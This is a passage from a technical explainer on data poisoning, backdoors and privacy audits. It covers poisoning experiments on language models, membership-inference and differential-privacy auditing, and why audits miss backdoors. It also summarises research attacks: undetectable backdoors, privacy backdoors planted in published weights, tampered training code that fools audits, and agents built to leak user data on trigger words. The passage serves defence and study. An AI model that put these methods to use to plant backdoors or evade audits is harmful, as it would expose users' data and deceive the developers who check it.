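| 50,000 | 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion | 0.6–20.8% |

Each of these settings had only one run, and the results are noisy. With the 4-billion-parameter model, 2,500 documents did slightly better than 50,000. Still, 250 documents were clearly not enough for this attack.

Comparing this result with that of Souly and colleagues by document count is not quite fair. Their documents averaged 1,680 tokens and those of Hu and colleagues only about 200, so 2,500 of the short documents contain about as many tokens as 250 of the long ones. But even with similar amounts of poisoned text, the attack by Souly and colleagues worked on every model, while the one by Hu and colleagues worked on at most 1.4 percent of prompts. This may be partly because Hu and colleagues were trying to teach a harder behaviour. Another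 reason is that they measured success after extensive clean training had turned each model into an agent, while Souly and colleagues measured it during pretraining.

Larger models are probably easier to attack here. At the 0.1 percent rate, models of all three sizes trained on the same amount of text and the same amount of poison. With the company-name trigger, the attack success rate rose from 13.1 percent for the smallest model to 51.9 percent for the middle one and 92.7 percent for the largest.

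The experiments by Graf and colleagues on company preferences offer another test of whether amount or percentage matters. They report their results by percentage, but trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so it is possible to work out the amounts:

| Model size | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Increase in preference for the attacker's choice, before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
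| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

The poisoned share differs by a factor of ten within each pair, but the effect is almost the same. The preference needed no trigger, so it was not a backdoor, and clean fine-tuning removed most of it from the larger model. But the result suggests that the absolute amount of poison matters more than its share for some subtler behaviours too.

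Training set size matters more for poison that makes a model worse at everything than for a backdoor. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted different shares of the training text and measured how much perplexity rose on clean text. The relative rise was roughly C × ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained, so a fixed number of poisoned documents does less harm in a larger training set. A likely reason is that clean text constantly corrects a model's mistakes on clean text, but it contains no examples of a rare trigger, so it does little to correct a backdoor.

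### What remains uncertain

None of these pretraining experiments used a model with more than 13 billion parameters, and many models in use are far larger. Souly and colleagues expect larger models to be easier targets, because attackers have more places to put poison in a larger training set while the number of poisoned documents they need stays about the same. Nobody has shown that this number stays about the same for models with far more than 13 billion parameters, or for behaviours such as writing insecure code.

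An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set, which could take about 190,000 attempts using website comments. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, considers this a bigger obstacle than the number of documents needed. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

### The example corpus

The example corpus contains 260 billion tokens, as many as the largest model in the study by Souly and colleagues trained on. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per document, that makes 260 million documents, of which an attacker wrote 250:

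250 ÷ 260,000,000 ≈ 0.000096%

This is a little lower than the 0.00016 percent in the real experiment because the poisoned documents there were longer.

The table compares this attack with two larger ones, one using the highest of the reduced amounts of poison that Hu and colleagues tried and the other using the old assumption of 0.1 percent. The last row is for a hypothetical filter that catches every poisoned document but also flags 1 percent of harmless ones.

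| | 250 poisoned documents | 50,000 | 260,000 (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents to read for an even chance of finding a poisoned one | 720,000 | 3,600 | 700 |
| Harmless documents flagged for each poisoned one | 10,400 | 52 | 10 |

At a minute per document, 700 documents take about 12 hours, while 720,000 take 500 days nonstop. A defender should plan for the small number, even though the more harmful attacks seem to need more documents, because a check that can find 250 poisoned documents should also detect 50,000.

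The small number helps the defender in one way, because a filter could stop the attack by removing relatively few documents. Removing 150 of the 250 would leave 100, which Souly and colleagues found to be too few at every model size they tried. An attacker who expected such a filter could plant more.

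## Running a privacy audit and reading its result

Nobody can read 260 million documents, so a developer might hope to learn about the training data by testing the finished model. A privacy audit is one such test. The auditor acts as an attacker and tries to guess which examples the model trained on, or to make it reproduce them. If the developer promises a mathematical guarantee of privacy, the auditor can also check whether the results are consistent with it.

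### Guessing what was in the training set

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes membership inference as a game. One player trains a model and flips a coin. They pick an example from the training set if the coin lands heads, or one the model has never seen if it lands tails. The other player receives the example, queries the model, and guesses how the coin landed.

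The simplest strategy uses the loss, which training tends to lower on the examples the model sees. The attacker guesses "member" whenever the loss is below some threshold. Carlini and colleagues tried this on a classifier trained on 25,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, and about 60 percent of the guesses were right. But for the 1 percent of photographs with the lowest loss, where the attacker should have been most confident, only 48 percent of the guesses were right. Some photographs are easy to classify and have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them.

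The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, corrects for this by working out what to expect for each example separately:

1. Train many reference models on random subsets of similar data, so that half of them train on the example and half do not.
2. Record each reference model's confidence p in the correct label, and convert it to ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). The converted scores roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the scores of the models that trained on the example, and another to the scores of the models that did not.
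4. Compute the audited model's score, and divide the height of the "with" curve at that score by the height of the "without" curve.

Suppose the "with" curve is centred on 3 and the "without" curve on 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. A score of 3 from the audited model gives a ratio of e², or about 7.4, so this score is about seven times as likely if the model trained on the example as if it did not. A score of 2 gives a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way.

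### Why average accuracy is misleading

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1 percent of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05 percent of the time about any given person. Both have the same average accuracy, but the second is useless, while the first completely exposes the people in that 0.1 percent.

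A better measure uses two rates. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attacker correctly calls members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly calls members. The auditor fixes a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1 percent, and reports the true positive rate at that setting. On CIFAR-10, the two measures rank the attacks differently:

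| Attack | Average accuracy | True positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| An older attack that makes confident guesses only about unusual pictures | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA with 256 reference models | 63.8% | 8.4% |

With 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, LiRA at this setting would flag 2,100 members and 25 non-members, so almost 99 percent of the candidates it flagged would be members. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, that share would fall below half.

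*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found LiRA less effective than earlier tests had suggested once the training methods and the attacker's knowledge were more realistic. The examples it flagged at extremely low false positive rates often changed from one run to the next, although its ranking of examples by risk was more stable. An auditor should therefore be wary of naming particular people as exposed on the basis of one run. The paper also found that the ratio of the model's test loss to its training loss was closely related to LiRA's success, so an auditor can use it as a warning sign without running an attack.

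### Differential privacy and its audit

Differential privacy is a guarantee about the training algorithm, not about one finished model. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. Let M be the training algorithm, D and D′ two datasets that differ only in that one of them contains one extra example, and S any set of possible models. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S:

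P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

For instance, S could be all the models with a low loss on Anna's medical record. If ε is 0.1, adding her record to the training data can raise the chance of getting such a model by a factor of at most 1.11, so the model reveals very little about whether she was included. If ε is 4.6, the factor can be as high as 100. δ is a small allowance for exceptions, often around 0.00001.

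A developer who trains with differential privacy has a proof that ε is at most some value. An audit shows that ε is at least some value. If the audit's lower bound is higher than the proven upper bound, there is an error in the proof or in the code (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023, *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*).

To get a lower bound, the auditor makes up an example, called a canary, and trains some models with it and some without. The auditor then uses membership inference to guess, for each model, whether the canary was there. Let S be the set of models for which the guess is "present". The two probabilities in the definition are then the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR), and rearranging gives the bound:

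TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ
ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) ÷ FPR)

If an auditor detects the canary in 10 percent of the models trained on it and wrongly reports it in 0.1 percent of the others, and δ is negligible, then ε ≥ ln(0.10 ÷ 0.001) = ln(100) ≈ 4.6. This result would contradict a developer's claim that ε is 2.

*Canaries in the Bank* (2026) derives a second bound in the same way from the guesses of "absent" and uses the higher of the two. Here the second bound is only ln(0.999 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 0.1, because the auditor missed the canary 90% of the time.

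These rates are estimates from a limited number of trials, and luck could have inflated the result. A careful auditor therefore replaces the true positive rate with the lowest value plausible given the data, and the false positive rate with the highest. Suppose the rates above came from 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without, giving 100 correct detections and one false alarm. One false alarm in 1,000 is compatible with an actual false positive rate of more than 0.5 percent. After both replacements, the bound falls from 4.6 to about 2.7 at 95 percent confidence. With 100,000 models of each kind and the same rates, it would be about 4.4.

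### Poisoned examples as the auditor's tool

An auditor wants canaries that affect the model as strongly as possible, and poisoned samples are designed to do that. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, used them to measure privacy. They took a dataset, replaced k of its examples with poisoned ones, trained many models on each version, and tested every model for the effect of the poison. If the effect appears in a share p₁ of the models trained on the poisoned version and a share p₀ of the others, then, ignoring δ:

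ε ≥ ln(p₁ ÷ p₀) ÷ k

The division by k is there because ε limits the influence of one example, and k examples together can have more.

An ordinary backdoor worked poorly in the audit. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, a trigger like the one in BadNets gave a bound of at most 0.11, even when training added no noise and so offered no privacy guarantee. Differentially private training had weakened the backdoor by limiting how far any one example can move the weights. Jagielski and colleagues designed poison that pushes the model in a direction in which it normally varies little, so that even a small push is noticeable. Their bounds were about ten times higher than those from earlier methods, and within about a factor of ten of the proven upper limits.

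The number of trials also limits what an audit can prove. With 500 models of each kind and every guess correct, an audit can show with 99 percent confidence only that ε is at least 4.54, even if the real value is 50.

A successful attack therefore proves that ε is at least some value. A failed attack does not prove that ε is small, because a better attack might have succeeded. It also provides no evidence about who else altered the data. Jagielski and colleagues did not think this method could measure privacy definitively, because nobody can anticipate all future attacks.

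Data owners can use the same trick. *Hide in Plain Sight* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how they can add a faint trigger to some of their pictures, with correct labels, before putting them online. If a model later responds to the trigger, the owner has evidence that it trained on those pictures.

### Auditing with one training run

Training hundreds of models is practical for small image classifiers but infeasible for large language models. Steinke and colleagues found a way to run the audit by training only one model. The auditor prepares many canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor scores all the canaries, guesses that those with the highest scores were included and those with the lowest were not, and makes no guess about the rest. Each canary roughly takes the place of a separate training run.

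If δ is negligible, differential privacy limits the expected share of correct guesses to e^ε ÷ (e^ε + 1). A much higher share is therefore evidence that ε is larger than promised. The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries:

| Proven upper limit on ε | Highest expected share of correct guesses | Lower bound from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 1.8 |
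| 8 | 99.97% | 3.5 |

The gap between the upper and lower limits could mean that the model is more private than the proof guarantees or that the attack was too weak, and the audit cannot show which. The lower limits are also slightly inflated, because the researchers tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result.

These results came from a very powerful auditor, who saw the weights after every training step and could choose exactly how each canary would change them. The method was much weaker when the auditor could only add real images and look at the final model. Adding more ordinary training data weakened it further, which is a problem for anyone auditing a model with a huge training set.

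The method itself causes part of the gap. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) notes that the bound can fall short of the true ε even in a simple case where the auditor tunes every setting carefully. Later methods extract more information from the same run. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes one that checks the whole trade-off between true and false positives, not just a single pair of ε and δ.

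Better canaries can also raise the bound. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) used a computer search to find images whose presence in the training data would be easiest to detect from the model. With the stronger of two auditing procedures, these images gave bounds several times higher than those in earlier work. The improvement was less reliable when ε was 1, probably because the noise that protects privacy at that level hides most of the signal.

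### Extracting training text

In an extraction audit, the auditor gives the model the beginning of a training document, often 50 tokens, and checks whether the model continues with the real text. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) classifies extraction as a stronger attack than membership inference because it recovers the data itself.

One attempt per document is not enough, because a model's output is usually partly random and an attacker can keep trying. If the model produces the passage with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in 100,000, it takes about 230,000 attempts to have a 90 percent chance of seeing the passage.

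The auditor also needs a comparison with text that was not in the training data, to rule out lucky guesses. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) write two sets of canaries in the same way and include only one in the training data. They prompt the model for the last ten tokens of each canary, allow up to five small errors, and subtract the number of successes on the excluded set from the number on the included set.

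### How well audits work on language models

LiRA needs reference models that resemble the audited one, so for a long time researchers could only guess how well it would work on pretrained language models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to find out. Each had 10 million to 1 billion parameters and was trained on up to 50 million documents.

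The study reported the attack's AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random member above a random non-member. Pure guessing gives 0.5. For models that went through the data once, with about 20 training tokens per parameter, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, and larger models were not consistently easier or harder to attack. Other training set-ups leaked more. For models with 140 million parameters, the AUC was 0.753 after one pass through a smaller set of about 1 million documents, and 0.797 after ten passes through the full-sized set. AUC is an average, so it has the weakness that Carlini and colleagues warned about, but the guesses about individual documents were also unstable, and many could flip with the order of the training data.

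Most of these attacks used 128 reference models. A developer training on the example corpus would need another 128 pretraining runs to match that. Attacks that skip the reference models take less compute but often do little better than chance. Some studies reported an AUC of around 0.8 for such attacks, but their non-members were texts from after the model's training cutoff, so the scores may only reflect differences between old and new text.

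Hayes and colleagues also checked whether membership inference predicts extraction. Of the 1,000 documents that LiRA rated most likely to be members, 713 really were, yet even the easiest of these to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts. An auditor who wants to know about both kinds of leakage therefore has to test for each. The result does not show that extraction is rare in general, because others have extracted plenty of text from GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

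Fine-tuning is easier to audit because the auditor can use the original pretrained model as the reference. Mitchell and colleagues score a canary by how much fine-tuning raised its log probability. They generate the canaries by prompting the pretrained model for emails at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. The resulting emails are odd enough to stand out but similar enough to normal text for the model to learn.

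The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, on emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. The new canaries gave stronger signals than random tokens, real emails or templates filled with invented personal details. In tests with differential privacy, they sometimes leaked when no other type of canary showed significant leakage, so an auditor who used only the older types would have passed those models. The main experiments made leakage easier to detect, though, because the researchers repeated each of 3,000 canaries ten times, which made up 6.4 percent of the training data. A developer would probably not want that much strange text in the training data for a real product.

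Some companies keep the fine-tuned model private and release only text that it generates. Mitchell and colleagues also audited this approach by fine-tuning a second model on 100,000 of the first model's emails and testing the second model for the original canaries. The second model leaked less than the first, but they could still reconstruct some of the canaries.

### What a passed audit supports

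An auditor who finds nothing can claim that a particular set of attacks, with a given level of access to the model and a given number of trials, revealed no significant leakage of the examples tested. The report must state each of these details to be useful. Mitchell and colleagues call a good result necessary but often insufficient for considering a model private.

A privacy audit's result applies only to the attacks the auditor tried, as Chen and Pattabiraman (2025) showed in *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models*. They altered the training code of image classifiers so that each model memorised a set of secret made-up samples. The model's outputs on those samples encoded which real examples were in the training set. Under standard audits, the models looked about as private as normal ones, and their accuracy fell by less than 1 percent on average. But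 someone who knew the secret samples could identify more than 99 percent of the training examples at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent.

The table applies this to some possible results, for a developer who promises an ε of 2.

| Result | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| The lower bound on ε is 3, at 95% confidence | The promise is very probably false, because of an error in the proof or the code. |
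| The lower bound on ε is 0.4 | The result is compatible with the promise but does not confirm it. The audit alone would also allow an ε of 10. |
| The true positive rate is 0.1% at a false positive rate of 0.1% | This attack did no better than chance on the examples tested. |
| The model reproduced no canaries in 100 attempts each | The model is unlikely to reproduce these canaries from these prompts in a few attempts. It might do so in 100,000, or reproduce other text. |

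## Why a passed privacy audit says little about poisoning

A privacy audit compares a model's behaviour on training examples with its behaviour on other examples. The auditor usually has no input that contains an attacker's trigger, so the audit tests the model only under conditions in which a backdoor has no effect.

### The argument in steps

Suppose a developer has two models, one clean and one with a backdoor. They give identical outputs on every input that lacks the trigger, and an auditor tests both only on such inputs.

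1. The auditor sends the same first query to both models, having no information yet that could tell them apart.
2. Both models give the same output, because the query does not contain the trigger.
3. The auditor uses what they have learned to choose the next query. They have learned the same thing about both models, so the next query is also the same.
4. This continues until the audit ends. The two sets of answers are identical, and so is any score the auditor calculates from them.

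If the audit involves chance, the two scores have the same probability distribution, though their values may differ. More queries or a better formula would not help. The argument applies to loss thresholds, LiRA and extraction because each calculates its result from the model's outputs.

Real models never match this closely. Training on poisoned samples changes the weights and so slightly changes the outputs on clean inputs, which an audit can detect. But two clean models trained on the same data in a different order also differ slightly, so the auditor could not tell that poison was the cause. A query might also contain the trigger by accident. The audit would then record an unusual loss on one example among thousands, and the auditor would have little reason to investigate it.

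The argument does not apply to an auditor who knows the trigger. The data owners described by Chen and colleagues can test for the trigger in their own pictures because they chose it. The argument also does not apply to someone who inspects the weights, which must differ between the two models. Some privacy auditors do use the weights, but they look for traces of their own canaries, not for hidden behaviour.

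### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An attacker who controls training can very nearly satisfy the assumption that the two models agree on every input without the trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company could add a backdoor and then sell applicants advice on which small details to change, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the bank's model approves them.

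The backdoor relies on digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. The model behaves normally unless the application carries a valid signature hidden in its details. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the clean and backdoored models differ, and cryptographers believe no practical amount of computing can do that. Seeing some of the doctored applications would not help the bank create a new one.

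Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result for certain simple kinds of model. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect the backdoor, even given the weights and all the training data. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses the same definition of undetectability for a wider range of models.

These proofs assume that the attacker trains the model, so they do not cover someone who can only add 250 web pages to the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that a backdoor planted through poisoned data alone would probably be detectable, but they had in mind methods that look for statistical traces of poison, not privacy audits.

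### What a pass or a fail changes

A test result is evidence about a backdoor only if backdoored and clean models get that result at different rates. In terms of odds:

odds of a backdoor after a pass = odds before × (chance that a backdoored model passes ÷ chance that a clean model passes)

Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 models have backdoors, and that 90 percent of models pass a privacy audit whether or not they have one:

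| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a backdoor | 90 | 10 |
| Clean models | 8,910 | 990 |
| Share with a backdoor | 1% | 1% |

A randomly chosen model has a 1 percent chance of being backdoored before the audit and the same chance afterwards, whether it passes or fails.

It is not unusual for a clean model to fail a privacy audit. Chen and Pattabiraman ran LiRA on untampered image classifiers trained on five datasets. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, LiRA identified less than 1 percent of the training examples for a model trained on German traffic signs, but about 42 percent for one trained on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 categories. The traffic-sign model performed almost as well on new pictures as on its training pictures, while the CIFAR-100 model had the largest gap of the five. A bad audit result is therefore more likely to come from ordinary overfitting than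 from poisoning.

### A test on real backdoors

Goto, Ashizawa and colleagues (2023), in *Do Backdoors Assist Membership Inference Attacks?*, measured both membership inference and backdoors in the same models. They trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10 and added 250 pictures with triggers to plant backdoors, using four methods, including BadNets. They then ran LiRA, a membership inference attack, on each model, with 19 others as reference models. One of the backdoor methods is also called LIRA but is unrelated to this attack.

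| Model | Clean accuracy | Backdoor success | Correct membership guesses | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.94% | – | 58.3% | 0.60 |
| BadNets | 90.85% | 94.7% | 56.7% | 0.57 |
| TaCT | 90.84% | 80.5% | 51.9% | 0.52 |
| LIRA (the backdoor) | 43.49% | 16.5% | 50.1% | 0.50 |
| IBD | 71.19% | 15.8% | 55.9% | 0.60 |

The BadNets model was almost as accurate as the clean one and looked slightly more private, even though its backdoor worked nearly every time. An auditor who used these scores to choose the safer model would have picked the backdoored one. More poison did not make the backdoor easier to notice. With 4,000 triggered pictures, the share of correct membership guesses fell to 53.7 percent, and the backdoor still worked 94.3 percent of the time.

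Goto and colleagues also looked at why this happened and found that the BadNets and TaCT backdoors did not widen the gap between the model's losses on members and non-members. Pictures with triggers activated neurons in a different pattern from clean ones, so the model could learn the backdoor without greatly changing how it processed clean pictures.

This evidence is limited. It comes from one small dataset and one type of network, and only two of the four backdoors are a fair test. The other two methods need about as many triggered pictures as clean ones. With only 250 triggered pictures, they worked about 16 percent of the time and damaged the model so much that an ordinary accuracy test would have shown that something was wrong. The tables give no margins of error, so the small difference between the clean and BadNets models may be due to chance. The measures are also averages, which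 can hide serious leakage of a few examples. The paper defines backdoor success using the poisoned samples themselves, so part of the 94.7 percent could reflect memorisation of those pictures.

Goto and colleagues asked whether an attacker could use a backdoor to make membership inference easier, and concluded that it did not help. They did not set out to test whether an auditor could detect backdoors. Still, if backdoors do not make membership inference easier, an audit based on membership inference has little to detect.

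### Planted leakage that an audit misses

An audit can miss even the leakage it is meant to measure if the attacker puts it where the auditor does not look. Chen and Pattabiraman tampered with training code in a way that let them identify almost every training example. Yet at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, a standard audit identified 12.9 percent of the tampered models' training examples and 13.0 percent of the clean models'.

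Attacks that increase leakage usually change the model's output on the training examples, where any auditor can see the difference. Chen and Pattabiraman instead hid the leakage in the model's outputs on secret synthetic samples, one for each training example. To find out whether a patient's scan was in the training set, the attacker queries the model with the secret sample paired with that scan. An auditor who queries the model with the scan itself gets an ordinary answer. The secret sample works much like a trigger, so the argument about matching outputs applies here too.

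Adding a published privacy defence to the tampered code made the audit more misleading. On CIFAR-10, the share of training examples that the audit identified fell from 12.5 to 1.7 percent, which would normally be a very good result, but the attacker could still identify 99.7 percent.

The tampering almost doubled training time in the basic version, and someone who read the code could have found the additions. Chen and Pattabiraman therefore suggest that privacy audits should also inspect the training code, though they admit that malicious changes can look much like legitimate ones. They tested only image classifiers and did not try to get their code into any real project.

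Poisoned data can also make an audit's results wrong. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Pythia on 100,000 ordinary texts and 500 canaries. They counted a text as a member if the training set contained that text or a close relative of it, such as one with the same run of seven tokens. Poisoning lowered the best membership test's AUC from 0.647 to 0.089, which means the test ranked a non-member above a member about 91% of the time. Replacing one related text was enough to hide a member, and replacing ten made a non-member look like a member.

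A disgruntled author could use this method to make it seem that a developer had trained on their novel. Mangaokar and colleagues also proved that if an attacker can find suitable poison, a test that works better on clean data is easier to turn against its user. Their experiments covered only fine-tuning. For image models, *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in which someone alters the pictures the auditor uses as queries.

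### Poison that makes a model leak

Some poisoning shows up in a privacy audit because the attacker is trying to make the model reveal other people's data. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) starts from the computer security principle that there is no privacy without integrity. If outsiders can alter a system, they can often make it reveal its secrets.

In the main attack, the attacker adds several copies of a picture, all with the same wrong label, to find out whether that picture was in the training set. If the picture shows a ship and the copies are labelled "dog", the model learns to classify it as a dog. If the training set also contains the original, labelled "ship", that example contradicts the copies and has an unusually large influence on the model.

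For one picture of a ship, the model's confidence in the correct label was between 99.99 and 100 percent if it had trained on the picture and between 99.98 and 100 percent if it had not, a difference too small for any attacker to use. After the researchers added 16 mislabelled copies, the confidence was between 0.4 and 28.5 percent if the model had trained on the original picture and between 0 and 2.4 percent if it had not, so any confidence above 2.4 percent showed that the picture was in the training set.

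On CIFAR-10, adding eight copies of each target let the attack find 59 percent of targeted members, up from 7 percent, at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. The effect was largest for the pictures that had been hardest to identify. Adding four copies of each raised the share found from 0.1 to 43 percent. A version for language models used 64 poisoned sentences to help extract a six-digit secret from the training text, and cut the typical number of guesses from 9,018 to 230.

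Goto and colleagues included this attack in their comparison. Adding one mislabelled copy of each of 250 target pictures raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.92 and lowered the model's accuracy from 90.9 to 85.9 percent. An auditor who tested those pictures would certainly notice the higher AUC.

An auditor who tested other pictures might not, because Tramèr and colleagues found that leakage of pictures the attacker had not targeted stayed the same. They targeted 250 of 50,000 pictures, or 0.5 percent. If the attack finds 59 percent of targeted members and 7 percent of the rest, the average is:

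0.005 × 59% + 0.995 × 7% ≈ 7.3%

An auditor who tested random pictures would see a rise from 7 to 7.3 percent, which is too small to stand out. A real attacker might target only one person, which would make the change even smaller.

Tramèr and colleagues also tried to increase leakage for everyone. They gave the attacker half of the training data, as might happen if two hospitals pooled their records and one was dishonest. The attacker gave all of their own pictures the same label, and the share of the other party's pictures that the attack found rose from 9 to 16 percent. An ordinary audit could detect this only if the auditor knew what to expect from a clean model on the same dataset, since 16 percent is well within the range for clean models on other datasets. A drop in accuracy would be a better warning sign. When Chen and Pattabiraman repeated the attack on five datasets, the models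 lost roughly half of their accuracy on average.

Neither version of the attack plants a trigger that changes what the model does for its users. An audit that detects this kind of poison could still miss a BadNets backdoor in the same model.

### Privacy backdoors in downloaded weights

An attacker who publishes a pretrained model can also prepare it to leak whatever data someone later uses to fine-tune it. Two research teams described such privacy backdoors in April 2024, in papers that share the main title *Privacy Backdoors*.

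*Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who has a list of texts and wants to know which of them a company will use for fine-tuning. The attacker first makes a model memorise all of the texts, then publishes the model. When the company fine-tunes it, the loss stays low on the texts in the company's private data and rises on the others, and this difference helps the attacker identify the texts the company used. For image models, the attacker instead gives the model a very high loss on every target image, and fine-tuning lowers the loss only for the images in the company's data.

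The table gives the share of targeted members that the attacker found at a false positive rate of 1 percent:

| Fine-tuning data | Normal weights | Tampered weights |
|---|---|---|
| Text with simple made-up personal details | 24.2% | 96.3% |
| Text with more varied personal details | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| Medical notes with made-up patients | 2.4% | 93.3% |
| ImageNet photographs | 18.8% | 50.3% |

The tampered models performed about as well as normal ones after fine-tuning, so quality tests would not have revealed the attack, but a privacy audit probably would have. In the test with more varied personal details, the attack also exposed 66.4 percent of the members that the attacker had not targeted, compared with 4.9 percent for normal weights, so a company that audited a random sample of its own fine-tuning data would see far more leakage than it expected. The main language experiments used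 a model with 125 million parameters, but the attack also worked on models of up to 2.7 billion.

In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered a model's weights so that parts of the model acted as traps. When a fine-tuning example sets off a trap, the training step stores a copy of the example in the weights, and the trap closes so that later examples do not overwrite the copy. An attacker who obtains the fine-tuned weights can read out the stored examples. Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of pictures and sentences, though their changes somewhat reduced the model's accuracy.

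They also built a version that reveals whether one chosen example was in the fine-tuning data. One unit in the network responds strongly to that example and stays at zero for every other input, so its outgoing weights change only if the company trains on the example. The attacker can then query the finished model to learn with certainty whether it did. Because the target example is also the trigger, an auditor who tests 10,000 other examples finds no sign of the backdoor.

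Developers often accept a weak differential privacy guarantee, such as an ε above 8, because real attacks usually leak much less than the guarantee allows. Feng and Tramèr showed that this practice is unsafe when the starting weights come from someone the developer does not trust. Their backdoor, planted in those weights, leaked nearly as much as the guarantee allows.

Later work extends the threat to more of the fine-tuning data. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) reports that, under ideal conditions, the creator of an open language model could recover nearly all the prompts in someone else's fine-tuning data just by querying the fine-tuned model. Simple detection methods and added noise did not fully prevent this.

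A backdoor can also expose private information that was never in the training data. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, built agents that send a user's stored details to an attacker when a conversation contains certain words. Most users would call this a privacy failure, but an audit of training data does not measure it.

### Whether memorised poison would show up

The best reason to expect a privacy audit to detect a backdoor is that models tend to memorise poisoned samples, and audits measure memorisation. Besides the Microsoft study of language models, *Stealth by Conformity* (2025) provides some evidence that poisoned samples are memorised. It compared models trained on handwritten digits and found membership inference easier on samples with a backdoor pattern than on ordinary ones.

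However, the researchers had the backdoored samples and could test them directly. An auditor who does not know which documents are poisoned can only hope to include one by chance. If the auditor tests 10,000 random documents from the example corpus, the expected number of poisoned ones is:

10,000 × 250 ÷ 260,000,000 ≈ 0.0096

The chance that the auditor tests any poisoned document is therefore about 1 percent. For a 95 percent chance, the auditor would need to test about 3.1 million documents. If the audit uses only canaries, the chance is zero, because the auditor wrote every example in the test.

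Including a poisoned document in the audit would not be enough to detect the attack either. Suppose the audit tests 10,000 training documents and flags 1 percent of them as strongly memorised. If the poisoned document were flagged, it would be one of about 100, and the audit would give no reason to think it was malicious, because models also memorise plenty of harmless text. The overall score would barely change, since one document in 10,000 can raise the share of members found by at most 0.01 percentage points.

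An auditor would be more likely to find poison by testing the strangest documents first. This might work against poison that contains several hundred random tokens, but it would work much less well against poisoned documents that look normal. The auditor could also measure memorisation across the whole corpus and read the most memorised documents, but that would be screening the training data, and someone would still have to recognise the poison.

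Extraction that doesn't need a prompt from the poisoned document avoids the sampling problem. But a backdoor scanner that uses it must then test whether a suspicious phrase changes the model's behaviour, which a privacy audit does not do.

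## Controlling data sources, code and weights before training

The first useful checks against poisoning come before training, when the developer decides what to download and who can change it. Most are ordinary software security measures. They can show that a file has not changed or who published it, but they provide little evidence that the file was harmless to begin with.

### Recording where everything came from

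The developer should start by listing every dataset, script, software package and checkpoint, with its source, its version, and the person who approved it. If someone later finds poison in a public dataset, this list shows which models trained on it.

A bill of materials is a standardised version of the list. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can both describe AI models. Software can read these files, so a company can use them to enforce rules automatically. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a server cluster that checked a model's CycloneDX file before deployment and rejected a correctly signed model because of its licence. A similar rule could block models whose files list an unapproved dataset.

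However, someone who publishes a poisoned model can leave the poisoned dataset off the list. Sharif points out in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force that both formats record a model's ancestry without any cryptographic way to verify it.

### Hashes and frozen copies

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and cryptographers believe nobody can practically make another file with the same hash. The developer should compute the hashes when someone first reviews the data, and check every later download against them.

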